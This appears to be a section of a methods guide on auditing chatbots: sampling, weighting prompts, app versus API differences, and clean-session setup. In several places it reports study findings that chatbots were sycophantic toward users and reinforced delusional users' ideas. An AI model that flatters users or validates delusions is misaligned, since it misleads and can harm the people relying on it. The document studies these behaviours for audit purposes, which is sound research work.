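
A clean sample can represent all users if someone has shown that a user's history makes little difference to the property the auditor is counting. The evidence has to cover that property and similar prompts.

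### Does the baseline describe anyone?

Some researchers object that a clean session does not represent any real user. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) argues that tests of a model with no memory do not capture how it behaves in practice. It cites a field evaluation with 800 people in which users' accounts gave more varied recommendations than the API. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) notes that audits of political information typically leave out personalisation.

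Few people seem to create anything like a clean session for themselves. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), none of the ten participants looked for the memory setting until the researchers added a panel that drew attention to it. Ten people are too few to estimate how common this is, but the result fits the logged-in majority in Shi and colleagues' data.

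The same dispute exists over YouTube. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of election misinformation, used real people because the histories researchers build for sock puppets are much simpler than real ones. Adding a few invented histories to the clean sample therefore cannot fully answer the objection.

Defenders of controlled tests reply that these tests provide a reference point that others can reproduce. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) points out that audits with real users cannot isolate individual influences, which makes comparisons difficult or impossible. A second team also cannot recruit people with the same histories as the first group, so it cannot repeat such an audit the way it can repeat a controlled test from a written description.

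Repeating an audit later may not give the same results. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies, with about nine person-months of work, and found that the situation had changed significantly in three years. Chatbot companies also update their products often, so an unpersonalised sample is a reference point for one product on one date.

About one message in seven in Shi and colleagues' data came from a logged-out user, so some people do use chatbots without a history. The objection that real users have histories is right about most of the other messages. Clean sessions are a good choice for comparisons because they are reproducible, but their error rate may differ from the one users experience. An auditor who finds errors in 10% of clean answers can report that figure for people without a history, but needs evidence about the effect of histories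 before applying it to everyone else.

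## Choosing and weighting the prompts

An audit's result depends on which prompts the auditor sends and how much each one counts. In *Science on YouTube*, for example, Allgaier (2016) coded 20 videos for each of seven search terms. For the three general terms, "climate", "climate change" and "climate science", 5 of the 60 videos opposed the scientific consensus. For the other four, "climate engineering", "geoengineering", "climate hacking" and "chemtrails", 62 of the 80 did. (The counts for two terms differ by one video from those in his 2019 paper.) Across all seven terms, the total was 67 of 140, or 48%.

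The pooled figure gives every term the same weight, as if 43% of searches used a general term. Allgaier reports nothing about how often people typed each one. Suppose, to invent a number, that 95% of searches used the general terms. The weighted share of opposing videos would then be

0.95 × 5/60 + 0.05 × 62/80 ≈ 0.12.

That is about 12%, a quarter of the pooled figure, although the videos and their codes are the same. Opposing videos would form a majority only if fewer than about 40% of searches used a general term. This calculation still weights the terms within each group equally, although they probably were not equally common.

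Chatbot answers vary with the kind of question in the same way. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used a language model to rate the safety of answers in 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The model rated 33–48% of the conversations about symptoms or managing a condition as high-risk, but only 8–12% of those asking for general health information. Across all health conversations, the figure was 21–26%, depending on the country. An audit that used only symptom questions would therefore report nearly twice the overall rate, and one that used only general questions about half of it.

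### Why chatbot prompts are hard to list

Search terms are short, so many people type the same one. But a parent who asks a chatbot about a vaccine may write a whole paragraph, with the child's age, last week's fever and something a relative said. Hardly anyone else will send the same paragraph, so the auditor has to count kinds of prompts rather than exact wordings. The relative's remark may also be wrong, and then the answer depends partly on whether the chatbot corrects it. The parent may then ask a follow-up question that depends on the chatbot's first answer.

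A list of written questions leaves out most requests to make, analyse or find images and other media. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), such requests make up 7.8% of messages to ChatGPT, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

### Where to find out what people ask

The companies that run chatbots have the best counts of how people use them. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers on a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that nearly 80% were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. OpenAI now publishes such figures regularly, most recently in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), under a licence that lets anyone reuse them as weights.

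Signals gives the share of messages in each category but not the prompts themselves. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* lists what it leaves out besides business accounts: people who declared an age under 18, people who opted out of having their chats used for training, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI banned or deactivated. An auditor studying what chatbots tell teenagers about drugs therefore could not take the weights from Signals.

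The categories are also broad. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that "practical guidance" doesn't separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. They used a program to group 202,590 donated conversations by topic within each country, without fixed categories. Health and wellness formed its own topic in India and Brazil, as did translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and current affairs in Nigeria.

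An auditor who borrows such shares to compute an average over answers has to check that they are shares of messages, not conversations. Signals samples messages, while the 2025 study first sampled conversations and then took one message from each. OpenAI notes that this difference changes the results. In the Australian part of WildChat, the public chat collection, conversations about health, fitness and self-care averaged 3.13 turns (a turn is one message and its answer), and translation conversations averaged 1.35. If the two kinds of conversation were equally common, health would account for 70% of their combined answers.

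Usage shares also go out of date. The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. School holidays explain part of the drop in coursework, and new, more casual users also changed the mix. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) found that personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These figures would be poor weights for an audit of ChatGPT because they describe only Claude, where computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of use, against 4% of US jobs.

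Public logs include the text of the prompts, which the companies withhold. WildChat is the largest of the logs that auditors commonly use, but its users are unusual. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) compared WildChat's 37,845 Australian conversations with OpenAI's global figures.

| Share of use | WildChat, Australia | OpenAI Signals, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
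| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Asks the chatbot to produce something | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asks for information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that Australians may use ChatGPT differently from the rest of the world, though they caution that the two sources are not strictly comparable. The difference seems at least as likely to come from how WildChat collected its data. Hicke and Tomlinson found similar gaps when they compared WildChat with Microsoft's Copilot. By late summer 2024, 55.3% of WildChat conversations were requests for text generation, compared with 11.6% on Copilot, and 16.6% were simple factual lookups, compared with 49.2%. Copilot was part of the Bing search engine, which probably accounts for some of the lookups. But Hicke and Tomlinson also found that the later WildChat data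 contain huge numbers of prompts built from identical templates, apparently sent by programs, and they based their main analysis on conversations before September 2024, whereas the Australian data run to July 2025.

Nobody knows who the WildChat users are. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that some may have had low incomes, lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or wanted to test the model with prohibited content. The dataset leaves out people who used only the ordinary ChatGPT app and anyone who didn't want strangers to read their chats.

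Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking ordinary users to donate their chat histories. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people, who wrote most of them before they had any reason to think a researcher would read them. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so casual users are missing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited their 1,252 donors through a website for paid online tasks, and two thirds were men.

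Donors may also differ from people who refuse, and *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) provides a partial check. The researchers asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories for a second kind of data, and 425 agreed. Those who agreed had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, and those who did not had 0.259. This suggests that agreeing to the second request had little to do with how often people used ChatGPT. The comparison can't show whether the same was true of the first request, because all 767 had agreed to it.

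*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses a far larger dataset of 100 trillion tokens (pieces of words) that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers and other customers to models from many companies. The researchers saw no prompts. Their topic figures come from a classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The study also measures use in tokens, so one programming session of 100,000 tokens counts as much as 200 short questions of 500 tokens each. The data exclude people who use the companies' own apps, who are usually the people a chatbot audit is about.

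Surveys can include people who would never share their chat history, but they provide little information about how often people use chatbots for each purpose. Of Karnam and colleagues' participants, 45% said they used ChatGPT for medical advice, while health was the topic of 10.1% of the conversations they donated. These figures can both be right because the first counts people and the second counts conversations. Surveys also miss uses that people forget or don't want to admit, and they don't record the words people typed.

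Experts can write prompts without data on how people use chatbots. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say that research on the safety of chatbots' health advice rests almost entirely on cases written by clinicians, synthetic prompts and simulated users. An expert who writes a prompt knows the correct answer, and can include a rare emergency that a random sample would miss. But a clinician describing chest pain will probably include the details that matter and leave out those that don't, which a frightened patient may not manage to do. Expert prompts also don't show how often people ask such questions.

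No single source has both the text of the prompts and reliable counts, so the most practical course is to take the prompts from donated or public chats and the weights, as far as possible, from the companies' figures.

### Building the list

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate how often a chatbot's answers about vaccines contain an error.

1. **Define the subject.** The definition should let two people agree on whether a given prompt belongs. The auditor has to decide, for example, whether to include vaccines for dogs, or requests for a short story about an anti-vaccine campaigner.
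2. **Divide the prompts into groups** that are likely to have different error rates. A language model can sort a large log, but someone has to check its work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared their classifier's labels for 100 health messages with a person's and found 82% agreement. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as general information and a more specific question.
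3. **Draw prompts at random within each group.** If the auditor picks them by hand, the striking ones will crowd out the ordinary ones. Machine traffic has to go first. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped WildChat addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations.
4. **Add paraphrases** of each prompt, including some in the spelling and style of real users.
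5. **Weight each group** by its share of real use.
6. **Publish the list**, with the groups, the weights and their source. Real prompts can contain personal details even after automatic cleaning, as later researchers found in WildChat, so the auditor has to replace these by hand and keep the rest of the wording.

The table gives invented results for four groups.

| Group of prompts | Share of use | Answers with an error |
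|---|---|---|
| General questions about safety | 60% | 4% |
| Who should get which vaccine, and when | 25% | 8% |
| Symptoms after a vaccination | 10% | 15% |
| Questions that assume a false claim | 5% | 40% |

If *W<sub>g</sub>* is a group's share of use and *e<sub>g</sub>* its error rate, the weighted estimate is

Σ *W<sub>g</sub>* × *e<sub>g</sub>* = 2.4% + 2.0% + 1.5% + 2.0% = 7.9%.

With equal weights, the estimate would be about 17%. The weights are meant to match the auditor's mix of prompts to the mix users send, and so remove the first of the four biases in a clean sample.

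Dividing the prompts into groups also helps with rare ones. A simple random draw of 100 prompts would contain about five that assume a false claim, too few to measure their error rate, although such prompts produce a quarter of all the errors. With separate groups, the auditor can draw 25 prompts from each and then weight the results to restore the original proportions.

The weights will be uncertain. The nearest category in OpenAI's classification is "health, fitness, beauty, or self-care", which doesn't separate out vaccine questions, so the auditor would have to estimate each group's share of those questions from donated or public chats. Repeating the calculation with other plausible weights would show how much they affect the estimate. If questions that assume a false claim made up 2% of use instead of 5%, and the other groups kept their relative sizes, the estimate would be 6.9%. At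 15% it would be 11.3%. If the auditor publishes the error rate for each group, readers can redo the calculation when better weights become available.

### How much the wording matters

Paraphrasing the prompts is worthwhile only if the wording of a question affects the answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares repeated answers to an identically worded question with answers to paraphrases of it. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, rewording a question changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating it did. When Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, took TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, and two answers to different wordings 17.2% of the time. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of its questions right, so its results had little room to vary.

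Repeating a single prompt does not reveal this problem. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers had models pick out important genes from experimental data. Each prompt gave highly stable results from run to run, but two similar prompts gave different ones. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the difference in results may have been justified. An auditor who sent either prompt a hundred times would have got much the same answer each time and could easily have mistaken it for the model's answer to the question in general.

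*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that rewording prompts did not reliably change how often any of four models put the living creature first in a dilemma. In one dilemma, steady rain was falling on both an unframed watercolour and a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat. The researchers reworded 262 of the prompts and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning.

These results are compatible because the first study counts individual answers that change, while the third looks for a change in the average. If rewording turns ten correct answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into correct ones, the average stays the same. Neutral paraphrases may therefore have little effect on an estimate based on hundreds of different prompts but a large effect on one based on ten. They also matter to any claim about a particular question, such as whether a chatbot gives the right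 date for an election.

Leading questions can push many answers in the same direction. *FramingQA* (2026) tests nine open models on questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics. It keeps the facts the same and adds bias through a slanted question, a slanted premise before a neutral question, or both. Models that scored well on each version separately could still change their answers between versions. An auditor who used only neutral questions would miss these changes, and would underestimate the error rate if users' assumptions are often wrong.

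To measure how a question's slant affects the answer, the auditor can write leading questions in pairs. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) took 368 combinations of a treatment and a condition from medical reviews and put each into 32 questions, 11,776 in all, using templates that presented the treatment positively or negatively. In one positive template, the patient says that an AI recommended the treatment. Because the two questions in a pair are otherwise nearly identical, a difference between the answers is probably due to the slant. The weights should reflect how often real patients slant their questions each way, which the auditor can't learn from the templates.

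Wording can also make a chatbot less reliable for some people than for others. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) notes that users phrase questions differently depending on their command of the language, culture and dialect. If the auditor writes every paraphrase in their own educated English, the sample will describe the answers received by people who write like the auditor. An English-only list would also leave out prompts in other languages, and only 60.7% of the Australian conversations in WildChat were in English.

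### Conversations with several turns

An audit that starts a new chat for every prompt and stops after one answer covers only first replies, which may be a minority of the answers people receive. Karnam and colleagues' participants averaged 6.0 turns per conversation, so only about 17% of the answers they received were replies to an opening message. In WildChat, with 1.7 turns per conversation, the figure is about 60%.

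Longer conversations also give a chatbot more chances to go wrong. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rated each health conversation by its least safe answer, so a longer conversation is more likely to get a bad rating even if its answers are no worse on average. An auditor who compares single answers with whole conversations could easily mistake this effect of length for a difference in quality.

The simplest way to cover later turns is a fixed script, in which the auditor writes all the user's messages in advance. *This Treatment Works, Right?* includes scripts that begin with routine questions and move towards decisions that affect the patient's safety. Everyone who repeats the audit sends the same messages, which keeps comparisons fair. But the messages can't be adapted to the chatbot's answers, so if the chatbot asks how old the child is, the next message may be about something else.

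In 18.3% of the turns that Karnam and colleagues studied, the participant followed a direction ChatGPT had proposed. The share of conversations in which this happened at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period they covered. A script leaves out these turns because its prompts don't depend on the chatbot's answers.

The alternative is a simulated user, a second language model that reads each answer and writes the next message. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models this way on 806 tasks in six areas, including health, finance and travel. Each simulated user had a private description of a person, such as a patient who does not know medical terms. In five of the areas, every simulated user started from the same saved opening question and chatbot reply, so that later differences came from the continuation. The chatbots' success at the task and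 how well they met the user's needs both varied from one simulated person to another. The researchers also checked whether the simulators kept to their descriptions and to the facts of the case, because an invented symptom, for example, would make the comparison unreliable.

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, found much less variation between users' styles of reply. They turned 40 Reddit posts into opening questions and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, in which the simulated users replied in 15 styles, such as arguing, venting and asking for facts. They counted the persuasive techniques in the chatbots' answers. The topic made a large difference, with encouragement appearing in 53.1% of answers about mental health but 19.6% overall. The style of reply made little difference, except that users who vented received somewhat more encouragement and affirmation.

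The two studies measured different properties, so a chatbot may argue in much the same way with everyone and still help some people better than others. For an audit of a property like persuasion, a wider range of opening questions would probably help more than additional simulated personalities. An audit of advice that depends on what the user reveals needs both.

Simulated users have the same weakness as expert prompts, in that nobody knows how common each kind is in reality. Deng and colleagues can show that a chatbot serves one simulated patient worse than another, but not how many real patients resemble either. Donated conversations can supply some of that information. An auditor can also give the model the beginning of a donated conversation, including the chatbot's original replies, and collect only the next answer. This keeps the user's own words and a realistic context, but it requires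 an API, because ordinary chat apps do not let users write the chatbot's replies.

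## Choosing between app and API, and setting up a clean session

Once the prompts are ready, the auditor has to choose whether to send them through the app or the API. Allgaier's choice was simple because people with and without a YouTube account search the same website. But chatbot companies give different models to different customers, and using the API bypasses most of the product.

### Four routes to an answer

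An auditor can get answers without a user's history in four main ways.

| Route | What it removes | Whose answers it resembles | Which model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | History, memory, the company's standing instructions and most other parts of the product | Those of developers, and roughly those of people who use other companies' apps built on the model | The one the auditor names, which may differ from the version in the product |
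| Interface, logged out | Account history, memory and custom instructions, plus cookies if the browser is new | Those of people who don't log in | The product's default for visitors, usually without a choice |
| New free account, memory off | Earlier history and memory | Those of new free users | The default for the free plan |
| Paid account, memory off | Memory, past chats and custom instructions | Those of subscribers who have switched memory off | The one the auditor selects from the menu, unless the product redirects the prompt |

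The logged-out interface is the closest equivalent of Allgaier's searches, but some chatbots require an account.

The auditor has to switch memory off in a new account before sending any prompts. Free plans can move a user to a smaller model after a certain number of messages, so an auditor who sends 200 prompts in one afternoon might get answers from two models without noticing.

An auditor needs sessions on both free and paid plans to cover all users of a chatbot. Suppose free users receive 70% of the answers, with an error rate of 12%, and subscribers receive the other 30%, with an error rate of 6%. The overall error rate is 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 6% = 10.2%. An auditor who used only paid accounts would report 6%.

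### What changes between the API and the interface

Wang and colleagues put identical questions to seven systems through both routes. The systems were GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three sizes of Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. The questions came from nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Six covered school science, arithmetic, common sense, academic knowledge and popular misconceptions. The other three tested for social bias, expert factual knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. They ran every question five times on each route between March 6 and May 24, 2026.

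On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the interface, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6, and all seven systems showed a gain. API answers were also more consistent. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 96.9% for the API and 94.8% for the interface.

A gap of a few points in accuracy can mean a large difference in the number of errors. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, GPT 5.3 Instant answered wrongly 11.0% of the time through the API and 19.7% of the time in ChatGPT. An auditor who used only the API would have missed more than two fifths of the errors. Claude Opus's error rate on the same benchmark was 2.7% in both the API and the app. The gap was statistically significant in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, and in a few of these the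 chat interface was more accurate.

The API was also a poor guide to which system did best. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems by each route on every benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The mean was 0.52. The correlation was lowest where the systems had nearly equal scores, because small differences could change the order. It was 0.11 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with API scores between 93% and 96%, and 0.96 on the expert factual questions, where API scores ranged from 14% to 63%. The API can therefore distinguish a very good system from a very bad one, but it can't reliably rank chatbots with similar scores.

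The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the interface. They took system prompts that people had circulated online as the companies' hidden instructions and added them to the API requests for five of the systems. The mean absolute gap, which ignores whether the API or the interface did better, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (The gaps that the paper lists for the 45 combinations of system and benchmark average about 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, so the published means probably come from a different calculation. Neither version shows an improvement.)

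Adding the system prompt sometimes moved the API's score past the interface's. On the sycophancy test, where a higher score means less sycophancy, Gemini 3 Flash in Fast mode scored 85.8% through the API and 66.8% in the interface. With the system prompt, its API score fell to 55.9%. The added prompts did make the API's answers about as inconsistent as the interface's. Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight tests. An auditor therefore can't rely on reproducing a chatbot by copying its instructions into the API.

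Wang and colleagues could not verify that both routes used the same version of a model, so part of the gap may come from the model rather than the product around it. They also tested only one plan per company (ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro), so their results may not hold for free users. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and some prompts included as many as 25 worked examples, unlike the questions a parent would ask about a vaccine. For an audit of such questions, the study is good evidence that the API can mislead, but its 3.4-point gap can't be used as a correction factor.

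### Sycophancy and refusals

The study's largest gap between the API and the interface was in sycophancy. The test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It gives a model the same conflict twice, told once from each side, and counts the model as sycophantic if its answers clear the narrator both times. Claude Haiku did this in 27.4% of pairs through the API and 55.8% in the interface.

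Klem and Peters (2026) studied this difference in more detail in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, collecting 57,000 answers from four chatbots. Besides the paired conflicts, they used 1,000 posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. A language model checked whether each answer validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's version of events. The table shows the share of sycophantic results across all four measures.

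| Chatbot | API | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot of the four, is the exception because, in the paired conflicts, it cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API but only 43.0% in the interface. Klem and Peters suggest that cultural differences in its development may contribute, but their design can't test this. They also acknowledge that softened criticism is sometimes just politeness, so a higher rate is not always worse.

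The two studies disagree about ChatGPT, although both ran the paired conflicts on GPT 5.3. Klem and Peters found that sycophancy was 24.2 points higher in the interface, whereas Wang and colleagues found it 3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The teams may have used different plans, dates or instructions to the model. An auditor therefore can't assume that the gap found in another study applies to their own, even for a product with the same name.

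Even an API version that a company offers as a match for its chatbot can behave differently from the chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested two such versions, of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI describes as the models used in ChatGPT. A language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand, using paid accounts and temporary chats so that earlier conversations would not affect later ones. Two assistants graded every answer.

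GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, with more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT. The exact ratios are uncertain because each model had only 14 conversations per route and the two graders agreed only moderately. Since the direction differed between the models, it would be a mistake to assume that the app is always safer or always riskier than the API.

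In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked whether companies moderate the chat interface more strictly than the API. In October 2025 they sent 100 sensitive statements, on subjects such as religion, politics and violence, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the interface's answer as more moderated in 18 of 100 pairs for each chatbot, and the API's answer as more moderated in 9 pairs for Gemini and 13 for ChatGPT.

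This is weaker evidence than the paper's conclusion suggests. If neither route were stricter, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about one time in eight, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 almost half the time. The human annotators saw a smaller difference, with 6 pairs against 4 for Gemini and 3 against 1 for ChatGPT. A second judge, Claude Haiku, reported a much larger one, with 78 against 5 for ChatGPT, but it agreed with the humans on only 14% of ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier rated Gemini's API answers as moderated more often than its interface answers. The difference in length is much clearer. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long in the interface as through the API, while Gemini's were longer through the API. Length alone could affect an audit that counts errors per answer, since a longer answer has more room for a mistake.

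Smaller comparisons also found gaps in both directions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) had models score a pseudo-scientific claim, with higher scores meaning more support. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 63.3 through the API and 35.9 on the web, while the later Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15.0 and 35.7. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires and got less hostile answers through the API. The choice between app and API can also change which sources a chatbot uses. According to the technology news site The Decoder, researchers in Hamburg collected more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers to questions about the news and found that the API drew more on encyclopedias and niche websites.

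### A dispute over voting information

The choice between app and API became a public issue before the US midterm elections of November 2026. McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots and AI search products that the consulting firm Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

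Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. In 2024, AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* found that Google had put election safeguards on the web version of Gemini but not on the API. But if the web results were comparable, missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. The best evidence would be separate error rates for the web version and the API, measured with the same questions on the same days.

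The dispute also affects the overall figure. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, and Claude's true rate in the interface were one in ten, the combined rate would be about 10.6% instead of 13.9%. Voters would still have received many wrong answers, but Claude would compare very differently with its competitors.

An earlier test of voting questions had the same weakness. In early 2024, the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study tested five models. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reported that four of them wrongly said Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before an election. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* explains that the testing tool sent its questions through the APIs. The results therefore show which errors the models could make, but not how often voters who used the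 chatbots saw them.

### When to use the API

An audit of what chatbot users receive should use the app. The API is right for questions about the model itself or about other apps that developers build on it. It is also useful for trying out a long list of prompts cheaply, or for continuing a donated conversation from the middle.

An auditor can also combine the two routes by sending all the prompts through the API and a random part of them through both. The estimate for the interface is then

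*interface error rate* ≈ *API error rate on all prompts* + *average difference on the shared prompts*.

Suppose 8% of 2,000 API answers contain an error. On 200 shared prompts, 15 API answers and 21 interface answers contain an error, a difference of 3 percentage points. Adding this difference to the 8% gives a combined estimate of 11% for the interface.

The gain in precision may be small. If 11 of the shared prompts produce an error on both routes, 4 only through the API and 10 only in the interface, the combined estimate has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, compared with about 4.2 points for the 200 interface answers alone. The 1,800 extra API answers add so little because the two routes often fail on different prompts. In this example, the auditor would do better to spend the time running another hundred prompts in the interface.

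### A checklist for clean sessions

Most of the following steps come from the controls that Wang and colleagues used. They wanted to make the app and the API as similar as possible, so some steps need changing for an audit of what users receive.

1. **Record the set-up.** Note the product, plan, model name, settings, country, date and time. Screenshots of the settings pages help, because companies move and rename the controls.
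2. **Use a fresh browser profile.** If the audit needs an account, create it for the audit and use it for nothing else.
3. **Switch off memory, chat history and custom instructions.** Do this before the first prompt, and check the settings again during the audit. Disconnect any linked apps, such as email.
4. **Start a new chat for every prompt,** except in a planned conversation with several turns. Select the model again each time, in case the product has returned to its default.
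5. **Fix the tools.** Wang and colleagues turned off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't do so in Gemini, so they began each prompt with a request not to search. An auditor who wants to know what users receive should normally leave web search at its default setting and record whether the chatbot used it.
6. **Enter the prompt as plain text.** One interface turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, which can change how the model treats them.
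7. **Submit comparable prompts at the same time.** The researchers held all their sessions until each was ready, then sent the prompt on every route within seconds. This matters whenever the auditor compares products, plans or routes, since a company might update a model between two batches.
8. **Cap the rate.** The study allowed 150 queries in three hours and paused for two hours whenever a service reported that it had reached a limit.
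9. **Save everything.** Keep the complete page, including citations and notices, and log every failed attempt. Repeat a prompt after a technical failure but never after a refusal, because a refusal is an answer that users receive too.

The way an auditor counts refusals affects the error rate. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions about voting, 8 of them wrongly, and refuses the other 20. The error rate is 10% if refusals are excluded and 8% if they are included. The auditor should report the number of refusals separately so that readers can calculate either rate.

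Researchers can easily lose track of these controls. According to the main text of the study by Wang and colleagues, every query had a fresh browser. But an appendix describes one browser profile for a whole run, with a new conversation for each prompt, and another passage says later questions in the bias test were sent with conversation history. The difference probably did not matter much. When the researchers sent those questions in separate conversations, Claude Haiku's accuracy was 83.1%, versus 84.0% in the main test, and ChatGPT's was 93.7%, versus 93.9%. An auditor can avoid this uncertainty by having the software record the profile and conversation used for every prompt.

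### What the auditor still cannot see

Even when a session passes every item on the checklist, researchers cannot see the routing, the system prompt or any filters. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI had introduced a router that moves particularly sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and that researchers could not test it at scale through the API.

With only a few accounts, an auditor can also easily miss an experiment that the company is running on its users. If the experiment includes 10% of accounts, the chance that three independent accounts all miss it is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73%. With 20 accounts, the chance falls to about 12%. If one of the three accounts is in the experiment, affected accounts make up a third of the sample, although they are only a tenth of all accounts.

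Comparing accounts can reveal large differences of this kind. Wang and colleagues ran the bias test from three accounts with each company. Accuracy was almost identical across the Claude accounts and across the Gemini accounts. The three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%, which might be chance or a real difference. An auditor should spread the prompts evenly over several accounts and report the results for each. If all the health questions went through one account and all the voting questions through another, a difference between the accounts would look like a difference between the subjects.

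### Terms of service and rate limits

Companies sell API access so that programs can send prompts, though their usage policies still apply. Consumer products have different rules; OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025, for example, prohibited users from extracting output automatically. Wang and colleagues warn that such terms may prevent other researchers from repeating or extending their audit.

An auditor who breaks these terms can lose the account and all access to the product, and the company could sue for breach of contract. Criminal liability is less likely in the United States than it was when Sandvig and colleagues described the risk in 2014. Sandvig and other researchers later brought a case in which a federal court in Washington concluded, in 2020, that violating a website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the main US computer-misuse law. That ruling does not bind other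 courts, and the law differs between countries, so an auditor should get legal advice before automating an interface.

Services also enforce limits on automation. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate the interfaces but could not submit their prompts, so they entered all of them by hand. This was possible with 100 statements and two chatbots, but a larger audit would need paid assistants to enter the prompts or the company's permission to automate. Some services also refuse connections from Tor or commercial VPNs, which affects the choice of locations.

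Even with permission, the interface is slow. At 150 queries every three hours, collecting 10,000 answers takes 200 hours, or more than eight days without a break.

### Researchers' rights under EU law

The European Union gives researchers some rights of access to data from large online services. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has two provisions that could matter to an auditor:

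- Article 40(4) lets researchers apply for data that the public can't see. A national regulator has to approve them first. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and protect the data, and their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections or public health. The detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025.
- Article 40(12) covers data that is already publicly accessible on a service. It is also open to researchers at nonprofit organisations that meet the conditions.

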